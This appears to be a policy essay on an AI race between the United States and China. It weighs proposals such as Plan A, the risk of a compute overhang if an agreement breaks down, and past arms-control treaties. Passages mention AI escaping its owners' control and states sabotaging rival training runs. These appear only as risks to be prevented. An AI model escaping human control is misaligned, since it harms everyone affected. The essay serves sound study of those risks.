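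Another danger is loss of control, since a system that can defeat the world's armies can also defeat its owner if it pursues the wrong goals. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the risk is higher in the same conditions that make racing worthwhile. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Only a very sudden jump would produce one, and that would leave little time to find out whether methods for controlling today's AI still work on its successor.

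Even if a country wins the race and keeps control of its AI, the few officials or executives in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its enemies. That would make a coup much easier, so Americans who want to race in order to protect democracy could lose it. The public would have had no chance to set up safeguards if the AI had been built in a secret crash programme.

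A country would have to avoid all of these dangers, so fairly modest risks can combine into a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance of a major war, a 15% chance of losing control of AI if there is no war, and a 30% chance of dictatorship if neither happens. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.7, or about 54%.

Brundage worries about some of the same outcomes, but his worries don't depend on one side winning. He thinks that automated military systems could react to each other so fast that a war starts before any leader understands what is happening. Terrorists could also make a biological weapon using AI that is several months behind the best. In 2025, he expected that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he thinks governments could not build trust and crisis procedures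 nearly that fast. The Cold War became fairly stable only after decades of diplomacy and strategic thinking.

Even if a race is this dangerous for everyone, governments might still run one because they distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Many people instead compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking a deal no matter what the other does.

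Whether a government prefers restraint depends on how much it values racing alone and how likely it thinks the other side is to hold back. Suppose, for illustration, that it values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 6, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 0. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is better whenever p is above one third, so inspections that are far from perfect could still be good enough. If racing alone is worth 9, p has to be above two thirds. If it is worth 11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the government prefers to race even when it is certain the other side will hold back.

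The argument depends on whether leaders think winning would be better than nobody building superintelligence. A government that took war and loss of control seriously would probably say no, but Trump does not sound like someone who would. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that he rejected Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins".

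Even leaders who fear superintelligence might race to build it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If inspectors could reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%, the same government would stop.

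Estimates of the overall risk are judgments, and people who have studied the subject for years disagree enormously. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, puts the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). His estimate is not specific to a race, and it excludes wars and dictatorships that people would survive. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, objects to putting precise-looking numbers on catastrophe and argues for examining each path to disaster and the assumptions behind it instead. This objection has some merit, but a government that must accept or reject a treaty will act on some view of the risk whether or not it writes down a number.

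### Could a race turn out better than that?

James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the RAND collection, doubts that superintelligence would end nuclear deterrence. A surprise attack would have to destroy nearly all of an enemy's weapons at the first attempt, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The enemy could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or make some decisions by coin toss, which no AI can predict. Even against perfect missile defences, the enemy could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. In Fearon's view, a country far ahead in AI would therefore still not dare to invade a nuclear power.

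If Fearon is right, countries have less reason to race or to attack a rival that seems to be winning. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a government could strike because it wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail. Fearon himself expects AI to make it easier for small groups to build weapons of mass destruction, and he takes no position on loss of control. His argument is a reason to think the worst wars are less likely, but it gives little reason to worry less about most of the other dangers.

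Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, goes further and argues in the same collection that moving faster could be safer. She thinks the dangerous time is before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. During that period, governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst. Once AGI exists, leaders could use it to simulate a crisis and see how the other side would interpret a blockade or sanctions. Wars often start because one side misreads the other, so reaching AGI quickly might prevent some.

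This depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress. Kreps assumes moderate openness, with published test results and visible data centres. She admits that a state might prefer to hide what it has, and a race gives it more reason to. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that openness would help in a race where luck matters a lot, but could do harm in a close race where small leads decide the outcome. Kreps also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. Amodei now thinks AI able to design its own successor without human help may be possible soon, which would leave little time to agree on how to use shared simulations. Her argument also leaves the risk of losing control of AI unresolved, since a faster race gives researchers less time to make the systems reliable.

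A more common view in Washington is that the safest race is one that the United States wins comfortably. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he wants to keep American limits on chip exports. The theory gives this view some support. In the Armstrong model with full information, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model, finds that a weak competitor will not use a risky technology before it has caught up, and that a stronger one will also wait if the two sides are only moderately hostile. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, according to The Korea Times.

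A lead makes a country safer only if the country slows down and uses up the lead. Amodei puts the American lead lower than Trump does, at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. If he is right, even a comfortable American lead is far too short. Katzke and Futerman would add that the Chinese government may act if it is losing the race, especially if Americans announce that they want lasting military superiority.

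Others think threats could restrain the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that if one state tried to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and hidden interference with training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Since each side knows the other can do this, both should be deterred from trying. The arrangement needs no treaty, and the paper says it more or less describes the world already.

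It would be useful if it worked, because governments could fall back on it whenever talks failed. But a state must know when its rival is getting close, and Kreps points out that most of the important progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. The state must also be able to stop the project. Mueller discusses how governments could harden their AI facilities or hide them, and a government that expected sabotage would presumably do both. Sabotage that came too early or hit the wrong target might start the war it was supposed to prevent.

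Brundage would reserve the threat of force for states that break agreed safety standards, because everyone would then know in advance what provokes a response. Without an agreement, each government has to guess what would provoke the other. Plan A's mutual compute destruction rests on a similar threat, but the two sides would agree beforehand on what triggers it. The threat of sabotage probably deters an open bid for dominance, but it does much less to stop two countries from racing at the same speed and both taking too many risks.

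### What one side can do alone

Without an agreement, companies and governments can still choose to go more slowly. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which Amodei revealed on 30 November 2026, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reported that Amodei called this a very substantial delay, given that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

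Lifland and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, although they suspect this is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff can find better methods and use them when the run starts. The delay still has some value, since stronger security might stop someone from stealing the new model.

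Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. This should have a larger effect, because it slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland's team thinks the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if it stayed in place throughout the period of fastest progress. Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The team expects that to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, if the law took effect in January 2027 and covered every small improvement in a model. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model, with wide uncertainty.

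More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies wrote in a July 2026 open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. A US law can remove the pressure American companies put on each other, but not the pressure from China.

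An American slowdown might persuade China to slow down too. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that the United States is serious about a deal. But when Amodei called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Xi, according to Alberto, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's proposal also included continued limits on chip exports, though, so the reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an actual pause.

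If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, this might gain six months to a year. Amodei seems to think roughly that much time could be enough to make the risks very small. Lifland does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and the United States cannot wait much longer than that unless China also waits.

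## Whether a broken agreement is worse than none

If China also agreed to wait, the United States could wait much longer than a year. But if their agreement later broke down, there might be more chips, methods and competitors than before, and the renewed race could be worse than the one they had put off.

The most detailed case for this worry is Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, which Tom Davidson wrote in July 2026. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, but he thinks it could make an intelligence explosion far faster and more dangerous if the two countries stopped cooperating. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then puts up enormous buildings of dry wood to study and guide the fire. The wood stands for the compute that the plan lets both countries build.

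### The arithmetic of an overhang

Under Plan A, regulators hold back software progress from about 2030, while companies keep adding chips. One of the plan's supplements has the world's compute growing by about 0.7 powers of ten a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year from 2034 to 2040. (Growth of 0.7 powers of ten is roughly a fivefold increase.) Davidson adds these up:

- From the start of 2030 to the start of 2033, three years at 0.7 make 2.1 powers of ten, or roughly 100-fold growth.
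- From then until 2040, one more year at 0.7 and six at about 0.2 make 1.9 powers of ten, or roughly 100-fold again.

By 2040 the world would therefore have about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

A developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and more experiments. Research speeds up less than tenfold, partly because the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. Davidson uses an estimate from Plan A that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases then make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and four make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year with the chips of 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

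These results depend heavily on the fivefold figure. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, gave a lower one in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. He guessed that ten times the compute would make research about three times faster, and a hundred times the compute about ten times faster. On those guesses, research speed would rise with the square root of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, assumes the same relationship but does not measure it.

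| Breakdown in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up on Davidson's figure | Length of a one-year explosion | Speed-up on the square-root rule | Length of a one-year explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 10 times | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours | 100 times | 4 days |

Even on the lower figures, governments would have very little time to understand what was happening. Kokotajlo accepts this, and told Lawfare that an explosion is already frighteningly fast and one ten times faster is worse. In the collapse he described, a conflict over something like Taiwan breaks the agreement after a few years. The two sides stop showing each other their research, each assumes the other is now racing, and both have far more chips to race with.

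### What else would be ready to use

The overhang includes banned methods as well as chips. Because Plan A makes companies publish their methods, everyone would know how the banned ones work. A government that left the agreement could start using all of them the same day, though it would still have to train new models with them. Forethought expects the number of banned methods to grow over time.

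More countries and companies would also be able to race. If the world's compute grows 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, a country with 1% of it in 2040 would have 100 times as much as the whole world had in 2030, along with the published algorithms. In the racing models, extra competitors usually raise the risk. They would also make the limits harder to restore, because an agreement between two governments would no longer be enough.

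Plan A also lets countries build huge numbers of robots and automated factories. These could matter because, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* explains, AI systems can speed up their own development by writing better software, designing better chips, or building more chip factories and the industry that supplies them. If better software alone could not sustain an intelligence explosion, the other two might. They would normally be slower, because factories take time to build, but a country that already had tens of millions of robots would have a head start. It could also replace destroyed data centres quickly.

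How much of this builds up depends on the agreement. A state that left the MIRI draft would have much less to race with, since the draft restricts both research and chip production. Plan A argues that chips are easier to guard than ideas, which is partly why it allows the build-up. Plentiful compute also lets developers use safer methods that would otherwise be too inefficient, such as very large models that reason in text people can read. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage.

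### How the balance of power would change

In the Plan A scenario, the United States starts with 80% of the world's compute, China with 8% and all other countries with 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%, and the United States has less than twice as much compute as China, down from ten times as much. Under the square-root rule, its compute would let it do research about 3.2 times as fast as China at the start and only 1.3 times as fast in 2040. American companies would also have lost most of their lead in methods.

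A smaller gap in compute makes a lead much easier to overturn. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind and has less compute needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader.

Davidson worries that China could win a race that began in these conditions, especially since it has more industry than the United States. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably put the whole world under a single dictator. Mutual compute destruction would help the United States, because each country would keep a reserve of chips that matched its share before the agreement, and destroying all the others would restore the old ten-to-one ratio. But China would still know the latest algorithms and probably how to make the best chips, so the gap between the two countries would be smaller than it is now.

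An American official would probably call this damage, but a Chinese official might see it as the main reason to sign. *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a survey of responses to the plan, includes one critic's view that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would refuse an agreement that made American superiority permanent. Kokotajlo wants the gap to narrow. He told Lawfare that without an agreement, power would concentrate in the United States, and that a few Chinese companies slightly behind would be no comfort to a country like India.

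For the world as a whole, a close race increases some risks and reduces others. Two countries that are nearly level have less room to be careful, which makes an accident more likely. But a government that still has a chance of winning has less reason to bomb its rival's data centres, the danger that Katzke and Futerman stress when one side is far ahead.

A stricter agreement would not necessarily protect the American lead either. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would therefore lose part of its advantage under either agreement, even if the agreement held. Davidson thinks Plan A is still worthwhile because it reduces the risk of losing control of AI by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

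### Would the renewed race really be so much worse?

One reader of Davidson's post objected that some parts of research take a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to show a result, even a thousand times as many chips will not shorten it. Suppose such waiting makes up 5% of a year-long explosion, or about 18 days. If everything else runs 25 times faster, the explosion takes 32 days instead of 15. At 625 times faster, it takes 19 days instead of 14 hours.

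The estimate of a fivefold gain already allows for some of these delays, since ten times the chips would otherwise give ten times the speed. But Davidson applies this gain four times in a row, which works only if no step has a minimum length. His figure for 2040 is therefore probably much too high. The objection weakens the general worry less, because an explosion that takes a few weeks is still far faster than one that takes a year.

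Another problem is that Davidson's comparison starts from a disputed date. It compares an explosion in 2033 or 2040 with one that uses the chips of 2030, because the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes. Many people doubt that an explosion is so near. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo, cited research in which AI systems were bad at coming up with original research questions. Kokotajlo replied that his team's earlier forecast, *AI 2027*, had not expected AI to automate AI research before mid-2027, and that his own best guess was now around 2028. The interview took place in August 2026, and evidence about what AI cannot do tends to go out of date within months.

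If the sceptics are right, however, much of the overhang would have existed without the agreement, because developers in a race would also have kept buying chips after 2030. If their compute grew threefold a year (an invented rate), they would have 27 times as much by 2033 as in 2030. Plan A's hundredfold growth would then leave the world with only 3.7 times as much compute as the race would have, and by Davidson's rule an explosion would be about 2.5 times faster, rather than 25 times.

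So the agreement does the most harm if an explosion would otherwise have come early, when chips were scarce. Another reader of the post doubts that current AI is close to an explosion but still thinks the chips are the main danger, because they would make any later breakthrough much more powerful. On that view, a race that funds ever more data centres has the same fault as Plan A, since both build up the supply of chips.

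It is also unclear how much speed matters. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, argues that the risk may depend more on what researchers know about alignment when the explosion starts. They would probably know more after several years of agreement. The review adds that an explosion need not go as fast as possible, since people and AI systems would both have some say in it. This second point is weaker after a breakdown, because neither government will want to go slower than a rival it has just stopped trusting.

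Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tries to separate the effects of speed using a model with two kinds of danger. The first comes from having a capable system in use and builds up every month at a given level of capability. The second comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties and depends on how far capability rises.

Suppose development stops for a year, nobody learns anything about safety, and compute keeps growing. When development resumes, it moves faster, so the world spends less time with each dangerous system on the way up. The total rise in capability is the same, so the danger from training is too. In the model's main scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A one-year pause at the very beginning lowers the risk to about 70%, but a pause that begins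 after about month 13 raises it above 75%, because the systems that remain in use during the pause are already dangerous.

This result suggests that an overhang need not be harmful, but it assumes that progress at ten times the speed brings exactly ten times the danger per month and lasts a tenth as long. Gan points out that if danger rises more steeply than speed, faster progress after a pause could increase the total danger. That seems more likely at the speeds Davidson describes, because researchers who have a month to test each system may catch a serious fault, but they probably won't if the next system arrives a day later.

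Plan A does not rely on these objections. One of its authors has written that the extra chips could easily make a breakdown riskier than having had no slowdown, unless governments have prepared to get rid of them. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that mutual compute destruction is a fail-safe that would leave both sides with roughly the data centres they had when they signed. Davidson and Plan A therefore largely agree about the danger and disagree mainly about whether the fail-safe would work.

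### What happened when other technologies resumed

If an overhang usually produces a burst of progress, there should be examples from other technologies. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a December 2023 study by the research group AI Impacts, found no good ones. It looked for cases in which something external stopped progress on a technology, the technology's most important input kept improving, and progress then jumped back towards the old trend. The researcher went through several hundred graphs, mostly from a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of different technologies, plus 21 case studies.

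The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses, and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, someone put one in a car, and the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again just short of the old trend. Very few people were trying to break the record, so this may show only that nobody had bothered to build a jet car sooner.

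Optical cables and particle accelerators provide little evidence about what happens after governments lift a ban. The capacity of optical cables grew steadily, paused and then rose quickly to the old trend, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation of cables needed three separate changes at once. Particle accelerators improved in bursts, each time physicists found a better design.

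The United States lifted its ban on alcohol in 1933, after 13 years in which industry in general had become much more efficient. The study found no reliable data on the cost of producing alcohol, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which would be odd if alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Nuclear power shows only how much recovery people expect from looser regulation. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter regulation reversed the trend. People who want to loosen the rules today hope to make reactors about ten times cheaper. If loosening the rules could bring costs down to where the 1960s trend would have put them by now, they should expect reactors to be a million times cheaper.

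Readers of the study suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which limited the great powers' battleships, as a closer parallel to an AI agreement. After the treaties ended, the United States built warships very quickly. Figures gathered in response to the suggestion seemed to show some catching up by the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not by the others, and the data were too unreliable to settle the matter. A specialist in naval history also pointed out that the United States would have built a great many ships for a war with Japan with or without a treaty.

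AI Impacts suggests several reasons why bursts are rare. Governments seldom remove a ban completely. In 1974, American scientists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and when they resumed a year later they did so under strict guidelines, some of which remain. Investors and talented people also leave a field that governments have restricted, and may not return quickly. And if the restricted technology is the main use for some input, companies will improve that input more slowly.

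These are good reasons to doubt that a strict AI agreement would produce a large overhang. If governments banned big training runs, chipmakers would lose their best customers and researchers would find other jobs. These reasons apply much less to Plan A, under which investment, research and chip production would continue throughout. Domestic bans have also ended gradually, whereas if an agreement between rivals broke down, each government would want to remove all of its restrictions at once for fear that the other already had. The historical record therefore suggests that a burst of progress is unlikely after a strict agreement ends, but it contains no real precedent for the collapse of Plan A.

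### What a failed agreement leaves behind

Some of what the agreement achieved would survive a breakdown, and the most valuable part would probably be safety research. In Gan's model, a year of this research at the normal rate cuts the danger of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been, and two years cut it to about 13%. The benefit remains after the pause ends because researchers keep what they have learned.

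No one has measured whether real safety research is that productive, and Gan chose the rate to match the guesses in Plan A. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan therefore tries ten versions of how safety research might work. In all of them, a pause that moves the freed compute into safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, by 21 to 68 percentage points. Companies would learn much less from a pause in which they used the compute to serve more customers.

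Safety research done during an agreement must also apply to the systems that developers build later. One of Plan A's authors imagines a long pause before 2017, when engineers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety researchers would have spent years on older kinds of AI and then thrown most of the work away. The same could happen after a breakdown if the racing countries switched to methods that the agreement had banned and few people had studied. This is one argument for allowing some progress during an agreement, so that researchers can work on systems closer to the ones that will eventually be dangerous.

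Inspectors and their equipment would survive too. Nobody has ever inspected a rival country's AI data centres, but if the two governments wanted to try again after a collapse, they could begin with trained staff, working instruments and a list of sites. They might also have learned how the other side cheats. However, each side's military could use the list to choose targets.

The delay itself is also valuable. If a race carries a serious risk of killing everyone, delaying it by three years gives everyone alive three more years. Governments could use that time to prepare for mass unemployment or to improve their defences against hacking and engineered diseases, and these improvements would still be useful in a race.

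The years gained by an agreement are worth less if they delay the race until conditions are worse. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* uses this as an argument against stopping AI completely, noting that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, collapsed after about thirty years. If an AI treaty would also collapse, it may be better to build superintelligence sooner, in good conditions, than later in a chaotic race. A failed pause can also make a second one harder to get. One of Plan A's authors warns that a badly run slowdown might use up the political support for slowing down without achieving anything, although he thinks even a crude slowdown would probably be better than none.

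### How the answer depends on the danger of a race

Davidson says his objection matters little to someone who is very pessimistic about the race. If an intelligence explosion already has a 99% chance of causing human extinction, making it a hundred times faster can add at most one percentage point, but if the chance is 10%, it could add much more. In his example, the risk is low because a shortage of chips would prevent a software explosion. The agreement would supply those chips, so its collapse could set off an explosion that would not otherwise have happened. But companies in a race would also add chips, as the earlier calculation showed, so the agreement might mostly bring the danger forward rather than create it.

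A rough calculation can combine the overhang and the safety research. Suppose the agreement breaks down in 2033 and the explosion is 25 times faster, as Davidson estimates. Suppose also that the total danger rises with the square root of the speed (an invented rule), making it five times as great. This is like surviving the original race five times in a row. If the risk is 10% each time, the chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the risk rises from 10% to 41%.

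Three years of safety research at Gan's rate would reduce the danger by a factor of about 22. At half that rate, the research would reduce it by a factor of just under 5, which would almost exactly cancel the effect of the overhang.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race with no agreement | After a breakdown in 2033, with no useful safety research | With safety research at half Gan's rate | With safety research at Gan's full rate |
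|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 11% | 2% |
| 30% | 83% | 32% | 8% |
| 75% | 99.9% | 77% | 27% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 99% | 65% |

The numbers are only an illustration. A useless agreement does the most damage when the danger of a race is moderate. In this example, it adds 31 percentage points to a risk of 10%, 53 points to a risk of 30%, and only one point to a risk of 99%. The productivity of safety research matters at least as much as the overhang. If the research works well, even an agreement that collapses after three years leaves the world much safer than no agreement would, but if the research achieves nothing, the agreement's only lasting effect is a faster race.

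People who disagree about Plan A may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous an unrestrained race would be. Kokotajlo thinks people would most likely lose control of AI in such a race, so in his view little would be lost by comparison if Plan A were tried and failed. Someone who puts that risk at 10% has more reason to worry about Plan A failing. That person could still want an agreement, but would need better evidence that the safety research was working before letting compute grow a hundredfold in three years.

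## How likely an agreement is to break down

The more likely an agreement is to collapse, the more a government should worry about a renewed, faster race. No states have signed an agreement to limit AI development, so any estimate of that likelihood has to start with agreements about other things. A government can roughly estimate how often those broke down, convert that into a yearly risk, and adjust it for the terms of the proposed agreement.

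### Five earlier agreements

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years and to limit the total weight of battleships in each navy. For every 5 tons allowed to Britain or the United States, Japan was allowed 3, and France and Italy about 1.7 each. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had built yet.

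The battleship limits mostly worked, although several countries broke the rules or got round them. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed in cruisers instead until another treaty capped them in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented a ratio that made their navy permanently inferior. Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed, while the US Congress approved a series of naval expansions. The end of the limits led to a race, and then to a war. But Japan had already invaded Manchuria in 1931, and growing hostility between the members probably did more to end the treaty than the treaty's end did to make them enemies.

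The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted much longer. The first, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers and let each inspect the other's bases. It survived the collapse of the Soviet Union a few months later. A successor, New START, cut the limit to 1,550 in 2010. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, President Biden extended it for five years in 2021 without conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on weapons it did not cover. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. It is too early to tell whether an arms race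 will follow, but both countries have a kind of overhang, because they could put stored warheads back on missiles.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had some of the closest inspections any country has accepted. Iran put about two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) into storage and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad. In return, the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying, but Trump, who had campaigned against it, withdrew the United States in May 2018, a little over two years after the deal took effect in January 2016.

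Iran kept to the limits for another year, then exceeded them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with 20% before the deal and about 90% for a typical bomb. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The collapse led to a build-up by one side and then to an attack, but not to a race between the parties, because the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons.

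The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A leading scientist from the programme defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the breach in 1992.

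Yet this did not cause a race. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and it did not start again. No country has ever formally left the convention. An AI breach would probably be harder to ignore, since a country that kept to the agreement could expect to fall behind in a technology it cares about a great deal. A breach might also be harder to detect. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that limits on military AI are even harder to verify than limits on biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and often looks the same in civilian and military use.

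The great success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At first, its members agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Companies found substitutes faster than expected, and governments tightened the limits into an almost complete ban. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members stopped trading the chemicals with non-members. Every country eventually joined, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

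The Montreal Protocol also survived cheating. After 2012, factories in eastern China secretly made large amounts of a banned CFC. Scientists detected the gas in air samples taken thousands of miles away, the Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Nobody needed to inspect a factory to discover the breach, and China had little to gain from protecting the cheats, but neither would be true of a secret AI project. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, cites the Protocol as evidence that states have done similar things before, but warns against treating the proposal as normal.

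| Agreement | Lifespan | Why it ended or lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922–1936 | Japan rejected its lower limit | A naval race, then war |
| START to New START | 1991–2026 | Relations collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine | Too early to tell |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015–2018 for the United States | A new American president withdrew | A build-up by Iran, then air strikes |
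| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 to today, with a secret Soviet breach | No inspections, but little American interest in the weapons | No race |
| Montreal Protocol | 1987 to today | Cheap substitutes, payments to poorer countries and easy detection | Near-complete success |

The end of an arms agreement led to a race only when another party wanted more of the weapon and could build it. This is worrying for AI because the United States and China would probably both meet this condition on the day an agreement ended.

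### Turning the record into a yearly risk

A simple way to estimate the risk is to divide the number of breakdowns by the total number of years the agreements were in place. Measured from signature, the naval treaty lasted about 15 years, the Iran deal 3 and the START line 35, while the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted 54 years so far and the Montreal Protocol 39. That is three endings in a combined 146 years, or about 2% a year, though the result depends heavily on what counts as a breakdown.

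The Soviet Union was breaking the biological weapons ban within about a year of signing it, and New START had largely stopped working as a verified agreement by 2023. If we count those agreements as breaking down on those dates, there were four breakdowns in 90 years, or 4.4% a year. Excluding the Montreal Protocol, which was never an agreement between military rivals, gives four in 51 years, or almost 8% a year.

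Five famous cases are far too few to settle how likely an agreement is to break down, and other choices would change the result. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, lasted 30 years until the United States withdrew in 2002. The INF Treaty banned an entire class of nuclear missiles in 1987, and the United States left it in 2019, as Scher and colleagues note. Neither treaty had an end date. If both count as intact until the United States withdrew, the last figure falls from 8% to about 5%.

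A yearly risk sounds small until it builds up. If the risk is r a year and stays constant, the chance of a breakdown within t years is

1 − e^(−rt)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. At 5% a year, rt is 0.5 after ten years, and the chance of a breakdown is 39%. The table shows how much the length of the agreement matters.

| Yearly risk | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
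|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| 7% | 30% | 50% | 88% |
| 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% |

The risk of a breakdown would change over time. It might be high at first, while inspectors are learning their jobs and each side still suspects the other of hiding chips. *Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that an agreement could become more stable with age, because AI may eventually provide reliable lie detectors, and an official who refused a test would look guilty. Suppose the risk is 10% a year for three years and 2% a year after that. The chance of a breakdown within 30 years is then 57%, compared with 95% if the annual risk had stayed at 10%.

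The risk of breakdown could also rise as better chips and methods make dangerous training runs small enough to hide from any inspector. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two countries should get what they want from an agreement within a decade or two.

American elections are another source of risk, and they come on known dates. An agreement signed in 2027 would face three presidential elections in its first ten years. If each had a 10% chance of producing a president who withdrew (an invented figure), the chance of at least one withdrawal would be 27% before counting any other cause. Such a withdrawal is plausible, since the United States withdrew from the Iran deal and the missile treaties of 1972 and 1987. But according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, uncertainty caused by new leaders or unrest can also make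 arms control possible between enemies.

### Why the record may be too reassuring

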